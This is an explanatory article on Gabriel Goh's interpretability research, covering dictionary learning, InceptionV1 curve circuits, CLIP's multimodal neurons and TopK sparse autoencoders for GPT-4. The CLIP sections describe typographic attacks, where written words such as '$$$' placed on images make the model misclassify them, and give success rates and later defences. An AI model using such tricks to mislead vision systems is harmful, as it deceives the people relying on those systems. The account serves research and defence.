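# Gabriel Goh's interpretability research, from neurons in CLIP to sparse autoencoders for GPT-4

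## What had Goh worked on before the CLIP study?

Gabriel Goh is an OpenAI researcher who works on image generation and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. In 2021, Goh led a study of "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. Goh also suggested the central design choice of the sparse autoencoders that OpenAI applied to GPT-4 in 2024, and has led research on the company's image generators. Goh's earlier interpretability work consists of a 2016 essay on breaking a network's internal vectors into meaningful parts and a series of co-written articles on the vision model InceptionV1, published in 2020 and 2021.

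A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into long lists of numbers. Each number, called an activation, is the output of one neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a smile. Some features have their own neuron. Others correspond to a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. Adding more of that pattern to the activations strengthens the feature.

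The "smile vector", which Tom White described, is a simple example. White started from an autoencoder for faces, a network with an encoder that compresses a photograph into a short vector of activations and a decoder that rebuilds the photograph from the vector. He hand-picked a few photographs of smiling people, encoded them and averaged the results. The decoder turns this average into a generic face with an exaggerated, toothy grin on a grey background. Adding the average to another face's vector makes the decoder draw that face smiling.

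### The 2016 essay

White's method finds a direction only after someone has thought of the feature and collected pictures of it. Goh's essay *Decoding The Thought Vector* proposed a way to find all the directions at once, without naming any of them beforehand. It deals with networks that have an encoder, a decoder and a narrow bottleneck between them. "Thought vector" is Geoffrey Hinton's name for the vector of activations at the bottleneck.

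Goh reasons from the smile example that if some directions have meanings, the whole vector may just be a sum of such directions. Goh calls these directions atoms. The vector for a short-haired man in sunglasses would be the sum of a "man" atom, a "short hair" atom and a "sunglasses" atom, each multiplied by a coefficient for its strength. On this view, the activation of any one neuron has no meaning of its own.

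Adding two numbers loses information, since 7 could be 3 + 4 or 2 + 5, but a sum of vectors can sometimes be separated into its parts. Suppose the atoms d₁, d₂ and so on have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the vector is x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … . Then the dot product of x with d₁ (multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results) is exactly a₁. But a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, so this scheme stores no more atoms than there are neurons.

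To store more, the atoms have to overlap a little. The dot product of x with d₁ then gives a₁ plus interference, which is the sum of every other atom's coefficient times its overlap with d₁. Atoms with a coefficient of zero add nothing, so a₁ still stands out clearly if only a few atoms are active at a time and the overlaps are small. This greatly increases capacity, because a space with n dimensions holds exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In*. Storing more features than neurons in this way is now called superposition, and Goh had already titled this part of the essay "Ideas in Sparse Superposition". Goh compares the scheme to tagging pictures. The list of possible tags may be very long, but each picture gets only a few, and most of the information lies in which tags it gets.

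Finding the atoms is a problem called dictionary learning. Researchers had already found sparse structure of this kind in word2vec, a shallow model that assigns vectors to words, and Goh's step was to look for it in deeper networks. The procedure is to run the training data through the encoder, collect the vectors, and search for a dictionary of atoms that rebuilds all of them from a few atoms each. Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, who followed Goh's approach, state the problem in full. In slightly different notation, it is to choose a dictionary D and coefficients aᵢ so as to

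minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D aᵢ‖², with at most k non-zero entries in each aᵢ and every atom of length 1.

Here xᵢ is the vector for the i-th example, and D aᵢ is the weighted sum of atoms that approximates it. The condition on length removes an ambiguity, since one could otherwise double an atom and halve its coefficients without changing D aᵢ.

Trying every combination of atoms would take far too long. Goh used k-SVD, an algorithm from 2006 that alternates between two easier steps:

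1. Hold the atoms fixed and choose the coefficients. For each vector, a greedy method called orthogonal matching pursuit picks the atom that fits best, subtracts its contribution, picks the atom that best fits the remainder, and so on up to k atoms. After each pick it refits the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far.
2. Update the atoms one by one. For a given atom, take only the examples that use it and subtract what all the other atoms contribute to them. A singular value decomposition (the "SVD" in the name) then finds the single direction that best fits what is left, and this direction replaces the old atom, with new coefficients to match.

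The two steps repeat until the error stops falling. The final dictionary may not be the best possible one, and a different starting point can lead to a different dictionary.

Goh first tried this on a face autoencoder. Adding atoms one at a time produced first a generic face and then the local details that make a person recognisable. Individual atoms controlled the angle of the head, the lighting, facial hair, expression and the shape of the face, and a surprising number affected foreheads and hair. Goh could also use the dictionary in reverse to find all the training photographs that contained a given atom, such as the one for strong lighting from the front.

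The second experiment used the atoms to diagnose mistakes. NeuralTalk2 is a captioning system in which one network turns a picture into a vector and another turns the vector into a sentence. It captioned one picture "a woman is holding a cat in a kitchen", but Goh described the animal as a dog. The vector for this picture broke down into four atoms, which Goh labelled "dog", "woman at counter", "woman in front of cake" and "holding a cat". The vector therefore included the dog, but one atom combined holding with a cat, which is a plausible source of the wrong word.

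Another picture showed Lego figures with a keyboard, but the caption mentioned only computer equipment. The picture's vector contained a "keyboard" atom and, unexpectedly, a "skateboarder" atom, which was how the system had represented the figures. According to Goh, the sentence-writing half of the system could not fit skateboarders and a keyboard into one plausible sentence, so it left the skateboarders out. Combining atoms by hand gave similar results. When Goh added a "statue" atom to one for snowboarding, the system described a statue of a man riding a horse, presumably because its training data included no statues on snowboards. An atom that seemed to count up to four also turned "airplanes" into "knives", and Goh wrote, "I do not understand why this happens."

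These examples are suggestive, but they are not a test. Goh chose the pictures and wrote the labels, and in one case he left out two atoms with small weights because he considered them misclassifications. Dictionary learning also returns a dictionary for any set of vectors, even if the network doesn't build its vectors out of atoms.

Trifonov and colleagues provided some of the missing measurements. They trained a sentence autoencoder with a 500-number bottleneck and used k-SVD to learn 2,000 atoms from it. For each atom, they took the ten sentences in which it was strongest and scored how similar their meanings were, with scores closer to zero indicating greater similarity. On image captions, the method helped when k was small. The average score was −2.86 for atoms with k = 15, compared with −3.00 for the autoencoder's own neurons and −3.12 for random pairs of captions. With k = 100, the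 atoms scored −3.08, worse than the neurons. On lines of film dialogue, even the best k-SVD dictionary scored −1.88, slightly worse than the neurons at −1.85. A network trained from the start to keep only its k largest activations, a rule also used in OpenAI's 2024 autoencoders, did better on the dialogue, at −1.76. The evidence for k-SVD atoms as the natural units of meaning was therefore mixed, at least for sentences. *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding* (2025) applies a customised version of k-SVD to a newer type of vision model.

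Goh acknowledged that the essay left several questions open. He asked whether sparse structure comes from the data or from particular network designs, and whether training discovered it or the designers had unknowingly built in an assumption of sparsity. He also asked whether it exists at every layer or only at bottlenecks, and whether sparse coding is the true description of these vectors or just a convenient approximation. The last question matters most for later work, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations quite well and still divide them up differently from the way the network does.

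### Circuits in InceptionV1

Goh's next publications were on other subjects. ML Anthology's publication list, *Goh, Gabriel*, includes a 2017 article on momentum, a technique for speeding up training, and a 2019 discussion with eleven co-authors about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Both appeared in *Distill*, an online journal known for interactive diagrams, as did the "circuits" articles, which Goh wrote with Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others.

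In the circuits work, the group examined single neurons by hand and then studied the connections between them, rather than using an algorithm to extract directions from whole vectors. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. In *Zoom In*, the first essay of the series, Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one neuron excites or inhibits another. They make three claims, which they call speculative: features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions, circuits connect features in ways that people can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

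The earlier research relied mostly on two everyday tools, feature visualization and dataset examples, which Goh's CLIP study later relied on too. Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise and changes the pixels step by step to make a chosen neuron activate as strongly as possible. Everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the activation, so the picture shows what causes the neuron to respond. The picture may look nothing like an ordinary photograph, so researchers also look at dataset examples, the real images that activate the neuron most. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), by Schubert, Voss and colleagues, uses these examples to guard against misreading the synthetic pictures.

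The group's most thorough study was of a family of ten neurons in one early layer that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested these neurons in several ways in *Curve Detectors* (2020). Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when they rewarded variety. When they rotated an image that activated one neuron, its activation faded and the next neuron in the family activated instead. Drawings of curves at the right angle raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. For one neuron, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Strong activations almost always corresponded to a curve.

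Weak activations are harder to interpret and much more common. When activations were weighted by size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images. They had some evidence for this, since a closer look at what had activated the neuron revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but a large share of their account of the neuron's behaviour still depends on interpretation. Barely visible changes to a drawing could also move a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

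The weights provide separate evidence. Each curve detector is excited by simpler curve detectors in the previous layer whose orientation matches its own, at positions along the curve, and inhibited by those with the opposite orientation. In effect, it detects a small piece of curve at each point of a larger one. If that account is right, someone should be able to build a curve detector from it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues report doing so. They set the weights of a small network by hand, and its artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the neurons in the trained network did. This is better evidence than a gallery of pictures, because a network built from a wrong account of the mechanism would probably have failed. The group expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months.

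The effort required was one obstacle to doing this for a whole network, and superposition was the other. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships. They also found a place where the network creates this mixing. A middle layer has a neuron for cars, which responds to windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can distinguish them, and the network uses one fewer neuron. This example, traced through the weights, illustrates Goh's 2016 argument about overlapping atoms.

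Even the curve detector neurons leave gaps in the orientations they cover. *Curve Detectors* explains these gaps partly by other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later searched for directions in the same model using sparse autoencoders, a successor to methods like k-SVD, and found curve detectors that fill such gaps.

Goh wrote the 2016 essay alone. The circuits articles were a group effort, and their contribution statements credit Olah and Cammarata with most of the leading roles. According to the statement in *Zoom In*, Olah began trying in 2018 to explain neurons through their weights, and Goh extended this work by describing the mechanisms behind several neurons and discovering the first "motif", a pattern that recurs across circuits. In this motif, negative weights make a neuron more specialised. For *Curve Detectors*,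 Goh contributed significantly to the text and wrote the code for an experiment that traces outlines in photographs by adjusting a smooth mathematical curve until the curve neurons respond to it. *Curve Circuits* calls Goh "instrumental" in discovering many of the techniques for studying circuits closely.

Goh received smaller credits in several other papers. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), by Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, credits Goh with experiments that advanced one of its methods, which draws a picture of what a neuron's weights respond to at each position in an image. Goh's early research also helped reveal the rotated and mirrored copies of features described in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* and *Branch Specialization* (2021) list Goh only among several people whose shared research informed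 the work.

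## What did the 2021 study find inside CLIP, and has it held up?

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) applied the methods from the circuits work to CLIP, a very different kind of vision model that OpenAI had announced two months earlier. They found single neurons that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. They also found that this makes CLIP easy to fool, since a handwritten label on an object can change how the model classifies it.

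### How CLIP works

InceptionV1 learned from photographs that people had sorted into a fixed list of classes. CLIP learns from images and their captions, collected from the internet. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns each caption into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption, and away from the vectors of other captions. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity. For an image vector u and a caption vector v, it is

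sim(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a tabby cat", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no example pictures of the classes.

Internet captions name politicians, places and moods as well as animals, so matching them to images requires recognizing all of these. Many of the images also contain writing, and Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that the model was learning to read it.

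The group found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size but focused on RN50x4, a mid-sized version. Its image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The group studied the encoder's last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons.

### The neurons

The best-known example is neuron 244, the "Spider-Man" neuron. It responds to photographs of the character in costume, to comic-book drawings, to spiders and to an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawn faces or to text.

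The comparison with the brain comes from a 2005 paper in *Nature* by Quiroga and colleagues, who recorded from electrodes in epilepsy patients' brains. One neuron responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name, but not to other names. The resemblance to CLIP has limits. CLIP's neurons also respond, more weakly, to related things. For example, a Barack Obama neuron also fires for Michelle Obama. Goh and colleagues therefore compared the neurons to topics in a language model and avoided the term "concept neurons", which they thought would invite overinterpretation. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons rather than a neuron for each person.

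Other neurons respond to emotions, religions, brands and holidays. Region neurons respond to a region's place names, architecture, clothing and wildlife, and to the corresponding part of an unlabelled world map. The regions range from the northern hemisphere to the US West Coast. In its announcement of the study, OpenAI also listed neurons for art styles (numbers 75, 122 and 587) and neurons that appear to count (numbers 17, 202 and 310).

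To label a neuron, the researchers looked at feature visualizations, dataset examples and the English words that activated it most when drawn as images. Ordinary feature visualization works badly for a neuron that responds to faces, logos and words alike, because the result tends to blend these cases or show only one. Goh developed "faceted" feature visualization to deal with this. The method starts with a collection of images on a theme, such as faces, and trains a simple classifier to tell them from other pictures using the activations in an early layer. It then adjusts an image x to maximise

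f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

Here g(x) is the early activations, f(g(x)) is the activation of the neuron under study, and w is the classifier's weights. The gradient ∇f measures how strongly each early activation affects the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second term therefore rewards activations that fit the theme and excite the neuron. A picture steered towards faces will usually contain a face, so it shows which faces most excite the neuron, but not whether the neuron responds mainly to faces.

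The group used its own judgement to classify a sample of 50 neurons. It rated 76 per cent as interpretable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 88 per cent. Another 18 per cent were polysemantic but had interpretable parts, and the group could not make sense of the remaining 6 per cent.

The researchers tested a few neurons more strictly. For the Donald Trump neuron, they collected about 650 images covering the full range of activations, and a labeller sorted them without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. More than 90 per cent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The same procedure gave a more mixed result for an East Africa neuron. Its strongest activations came from flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. Labelling this neuron from its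 top images alone would therefore miss much of its behaviour.

### How neurons combine

CLIP's neurons are useful for tasks it never trained on. A linear probe is a classifier that scores each class by a weighted sum of a network's activations. In a sparse probe, nearly all the weights are zero, so a person can examine the few that remain. Goh and colleagues trained a sparse probe on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and it used only about three neurons per class. The right class was among its top five guesses 56.4 per cent of the time, which is poor for a modern classifier but surprisingly good for so few neurons. The probe used one bird neuron as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and another neuron as evidence for violins, banjos and guitars. Its weights followed a rough hierarchy like ImageNet's, although nobody had given CLIP that hierarchy.

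Captions can be read in a similar way. If you ignore where things are in the image, the match between an image and a caption depends on the product x_imgᵀ W x_text, where x_img lists the image neurons' activations, x_text is the caption's vector and W is a fixed matrix. For each caption, W x_text is a list of weights, one for each image neuron. The researchers used these weights to break emotion words down into neurons. "Jealous" became a success neuron plus a grumpy neuron, and "bored" became a relaxed neuron plus a grumpy neuron.

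To test these sums, the researchers took a blank image and artificially raised the activation of the top neuron in each sum. The score for the corresponding emotion word went up. This is direct evidence that the top neurons affect the scores, but it doesn't cover the other neurons in the sums, and the researchers had already removed some neurons by hand.

### Typographic attacks

If a neuron responds to both an object and a piece of text, then adding that text to an image should make the model classify the image as the object. Neuron 1330, the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and also to the text "$$$". When the researchers put "$$$" over a picture of a dog, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. This method, which they called a typographic attack, also works on real objects with handwritten labels.

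The group measured how often the attacks succeed by writing the same text at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classifying the altered photographs with linear probes. An attack counted as a success if it changed the top class to the intended one.

| Text added | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
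| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time. These rates don't describe a typical word, because the group searched for effective ones. They found some by inspecting text-sensitive neurons and others by trying short class names. The famous piggy bank attack worked only about a third of the time.

The group inspected neurons to predict how CLIP could be made to fail, then produced those failures, which is good evidence that it interpreted the neurons correctly. But it didn't report switching off neuron 1330 to see whether the piggy bank attack stopped working, so other neurons may contribute to the effect.

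### Harmful associations

Some neurons reflected prejudices from the internet. OpenAI reported a "Middle East" neuron (1895) associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron (395) that responds to Latin America. Neuron 1257 fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, which recalls earlier photo-tagging scandals involving other systems.

The bias also appeared in the response of the whole layer. Goh and colleagues compared the layer's responses to images of different words, after subtracting the average response to 10,000 words. The response to "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the response to "Muslims", higher than for any other word that didn't contain "terror".

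Goh and his coauthors treated neurons for sensitive topics as a warning sign, but did not conclude that every such neuron makes the model prejudiced. A neuron that responds to hate speech, for instance, might help CLIP match hateful images with captions that refute them. OpenAI expected the associations to persist in systems built on CLIP, even after further training, and to have effects that would be hard to anticipate. It suggested that interpretability tools could help people find some of these problems before deployment, and said it was still deciding whether and how to release larger versions of the model.

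### The missing San Francisco neuron

When the researchers ran their own photographs through CLIP, it could often identify a picture as being from San Francisco, and sometimes identified the neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. But they could not find a San Francisco neuron, and San Francisco did not seem to be a simple sum of neurons such as "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP encoded this information as a direction across many neurons or as "some other more complex manifold", meaning a curved structure that no single direction captures.

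This is a serious limit on the study, because the model can recognise a concept that has no neuron of its own, and even a long catalogue of neurons can leave such concepts out. This matters especially for the search for bias, since a harmful association could be stored in the same way as San Francisco and never appear in the catalogue.

The CLIP results only partly support the view in Goh's 2016 essay that single neurons have no meaning of their own. The group found individual neurons easier to interpret than random directions, so single neurons often do have meaning. But many were polysemantic, sometimes with odd links between their meanings, such as one that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

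### Who did what

The contribution statement lists Goh as research lead. Goh first discovered multimodal neurons, sketched the project's direction and the paper's outline, and built many of the tools. These included "zero-shot neuron search", which made neurons easy to find, and the methods for breaking emotions down into neurons. Goh also developed faceted feature visualization, building on a technique by Chris Olah.

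Michael Petrov and Goh found the Spider-Man neuron while looking through dataset examples. Nick Cammarata drew the connection to neuroscience that frames the article, labelled more than 1,500 images, and wrote the sections on people and emotions. Radford advised Goh every week and proposed typographic attacks as a research direction. Chelsea Voss tested the attacks and wrote them up. Olah wrote about the region neurons, worked with Goh on the framing, and mentored the team. Shan Carter helped with the initial investigation and the visual design, and Ludwig Schubert helped with infrastructure.

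### Reading and recognising

Later work has confirmed typographic attacks more firmly than anything else in the study. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words on them. They asked each model to choose between the object and the word, and compared the results with those for copies of the photographs with the writing covered. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, the writing lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. OpenAI's original RN50, a smaller relative of the model Goh studied, fell from 97.8 to 36.6 per cent. GPT-4o, a much larger system from 2024, lost less than three points. One architecture scored between 68 and 92 per cent on the photographs with the writing visible, depending on its training data.

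CLIP evidently doesn't have to understand a string of letters to read it. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) gave it images of 20,000 random letter strings. It picked the matching text out of the 20,000 options 62 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for real words. CLIP also connects written words to the things they name. When the researchers discarded the text encoder and matched photographs to images of written class names, CLIP was right 10.6 per cent of the time on ImageNet, where guessing would score 0.1 per cent.

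To remove CLIP's spelling ability, they then learned a projection, a matrix that keeps some directions of the model's output vector and discards others. This raised accuracy on photographs with words written over them from 33.0 to 40.6 per cent, but lowered it on ordinary photographs from 56.7 to 50.4 per cent, so the projection also discarded some useful visual information.

More recent studies look for where text enters, using versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and gives each patch a vector. An extra vector, the class token, gathers information from the patches and comes to represent the whole picture. Small components called attention heads move information between vectors.

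In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches went to that area. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads one by one, preventing them from writing to the class token. They kept a head switched off only if this helped on attacked images, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images had dropped by a full percentage point. This required switching off at most about a tenth of the heads. Accuracy on an attacked version of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, rose by up to 22 points. Raising or lowering these heads' attention to the patches also made the attacks more or less effective.

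This intervention, of a kind missing from the 2021 study, suggests that written words and visible objects reach CLIP's final representation by partly separate routes. That is compatible with multimodal neurons where the routes meet. The defence protects only the class token, but many systems built on CLIP also use the patch vectors, which still contain the text.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the reading heads without labelled images in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They trained sparse dictionaries with separate latents for each head and looked at which images activated each latent. Images that activate an object latent look alike, but images that activate a text latent may have only writing in common. They then redirected the attention of heads dominated by text latents away from the image patches. Averaged over five models, accuracy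 on the attacked photographs collected by Materzyńska and colleagues rose from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent for the method of Hufe and colleagues. That set has only 180 photographs; on a larger set of 1,000, accuracy rose from 55.1 to 69.9 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one percentage point.

A defence can work without targeting CLIP's ability to read. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) changes about 0.02 per cent of CLIP's neurons so that unusually large activations occur in the image patches containing text. This masks the text about as well as blanking out its pixels.

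### Neurons or directions?

Researchers have also found multimodal neurons outside CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes them in a language model that was trained only on text before being connected to an image encoder. Some of its neurons respond to specific things in an image and make the model more likely to produce related words. Such neurons can therefore form without CLIP's joint training on images and captions.

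The evidence for what a neuron means has faced more criticism. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which feature visualization shows arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the network handles real photographs. They also found that unmanipulated networks process feature visualizations very differently from natural images. These findings weaken the case for any CLIP neuron whose label rests mainly on feature visualization. They are less of a problem for the Trump neuron, for which the 2021 study had hundreds of real images labelled blind, or for the neurons that led to successful attacks.

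Sparse autoencoders offer an alternative to studying single neurons, because each of their latents corresponds to a direction. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) turned individual neurons and latents up to a high value and measured how CLIP's predictions changed across about 5,000 concepts. In a sample of a quarter of the units from one layer, neurons gave control over about 50 concepts and latents over about 550. A similar share of neurons and latents could steer the model, 10 to 15 per cent, so much of the advantage comes from having many more latents than neurons. The result still fits the suspicion about San Francisco, because it means that CLIP has no dedicated neuron for many of the concepts it represents as directions.

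Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, asked whether latents are also purer than neurons. They scored each unit by how closely the images that activate it resemble each other. In a study with 71 people, the score agreed 79 per cent of the time with human judgements of which set of images was more focused. At the last layer of a CLIP vision transformer, the best original unit scored 0.01 and the best latent 0.82, even when the autoencoder had no more latents than the layer had units. About 90 per cent of the latents scored higher than the original units.

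These figures don't overturn the 2021 tally of interpretable neurons, because they come from a different architecture, not the convolutional layer where Goh and colleagues found theirs. With an average of 20 latents active per image, the autoencoder also accounted for only 66.8 per cent of the variation in CLIP's activations. Allowing 50 raised this to 74.9 per cent but made the latents less pure.

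## What did Goh contribute to the GPT-4 sparse autoencoders, and how good are they?

In the CLIP study, people worked out by hand what each neuron responded to. A large language model has far too many neurons for that, so *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead. Goh was one of its ten authors. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A model then predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation scored higher the more closely the predictions matched the real activations.

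The group did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 per cent, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Many neurons may be polysemantic, in which case no short explanation would fit.

Scores improved when the researchers trained versions of the language model itself with different activation functions, the rules that turn a neuron's input into its output. Jeff Wu ran these experiments, and according to the contribution statement, "Gabe suggested the sparse activation function".

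A year later, six of the ten instead left the language model unchanged and trained a second network to find directions in its activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes the results, including an autoencoder with 16 million latents for GPT-4.

### From the L1 penalty to TopK

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Gao and colleagues took these vectors from a point five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and trained autoencoders to rebuild them.

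In the older design, which they used as a baseline, the encoder turns a vector x into a list of latents z, and the decoder turns the latents back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each row of the matrix W_enc detects one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's atom, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and b_pre and b_enc are learned constants. There are many more latents than entries in x, so something has to keep most of them at zero. The older design adds a penalty to the training loss:

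‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of the latents, and λ sets how heavily they count.

But this also penalises the latents that should be active. Suppose the atoms have length 1 and are at right angles, and the correct value of one latent is a. Training then minimises (a − z)² + λz. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, so every latent that stays active is too small by λ/2.

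TopK drops the penalty, so the loss is just ‖x − x̂‖². The encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The table compares the two rules on five made-up values, with λ = 1 and k = 2.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| With the L1 penalty | 0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0 |
| With TopK | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |

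TopK also lets researchers set the number of active latents directly, instead of trying values of λ until the number comes out right. In tests on GPT-2 small, it reconstructed activations better than the ReLU baseline at the same sparsity. It performed about as well as "gated" autoencoders, which avoid shrinkage by choosing which latents are active separately from estimating how strong they are.

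To check that shrinkage was real, the researchers kept each autoencoder's choice of latents and recalculated the best strengths for them. On average, the strengths rose in the ReLU autoencoders but not in the TopK ones. Correcting them closed only part of the gap between the two, so TopK must also have other advantages.

One drawback of TopK is that it uses exactly k latents for every token, however simple or complicated the text. A later variant, BatchTopK, instead limits the total across a batch of tokens, so the number can vary from token to token. It reconstructs activations better than TopK, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies.

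### Reviving dead latents

A latent that never reaches the top k has no effect on the reconstruction, so ordinary training cannot improve it. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of latents died in their experiments on GPT-2 small.

They used two remedies. In tied initialisation, each latent's detector starts out pointing in the same direction as its atom, so the latent first responds to inputs that contain what it would add. Training can then move the two apart. The auxiliary loss, AuxK, gives dead latents a separate task. It takes the error left by the main reconstruction, e = x − x̂, and has the most strongly responding dead latents (typically 512 of them) produce an estimate ê of it. The full loss becomes

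‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖², with α typically 1/32.

A dead latent therefore learns to represent something the active ones miss, and may then reach the top k. AuxK adds about 10 per cent to the compute needed for training. With both remedies, only 7 per cent of latents were dead in the 16-million-latent GPT-4 autoencoder.

When Gao and colleagues tested the parts separately, they attributed this reduction mostly to AuxK and tied initialisation. Some later papers credit TopK itself, including *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which applies a TopK autoencoder to a reasoning model.

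### Goh's part

According to the 2024 contribution statement, Goh "suggested using TopK, and contributed intuitions about TopK, AuxK, and optimization". He is one of nine authors but not one of the four listed as primary or core contributors. Leo Gao wrote the training code and ran most of the scaling and architecture experiments, including those on TopK, AuxK and tied initialisation. Tom Dupré la Tour studied shrinkage and trained the gated autoencoders for comparison. Henk Tillman worked on explaining latents, and Jeff Wu studied the effects of removing latents and managed the core researchers.

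Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced TopK in 2013, as the paper acknowledges. Goh suggested using it for this problem, where it became the central design choice.

The paper also cites Goh's 2016 essay, which used k-SVD to rebuild each vector from at most a fixed number of atoms. That work may have led Goh to suggest TopK, but this link is an inference and isn't in the contribution statement.

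k-SVD and the sparse autoencoder solve nearly the same problem. k-SVD chooses atoms one at a time, while the autoencoder's encoder picks all k at once, which takes much less computation but can miss a better combination. k-SVD also allows negative coefficients, while active latents in the autoencoder are positive. The GPT-4 vectors came from an ordinary layer, whereas those in the essay came from a narrow bottleneck.

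### What more latents achieve

Gao and colleagues measured reconstruction error as the mean squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average vector, so 0 is perfect and 1 is useless. For autoencoders trained on GPT-4, they fitted a formula that predicts this error from the number of latents n and the number active k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

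The fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. With k = 32, ln k is about 3.47 and the formula reduces to

L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20.

With 131,072 latents, the first term is about 0.22 and the predicted error is 0.42. With 16.8 million latents, 128 times as many, the first term falls to 0.10 and the predicted error to 0.30. Each doubling of the number of latents reduces the first term by about 11 per cent. Adding latents does not reduce the remaining 0.20 of the error.

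These predictions are for autoencoders trained until they stop improving. The group lacked the computing power to train the 16-million-latent autoencoder that far, so 0.30 is not its measured error.

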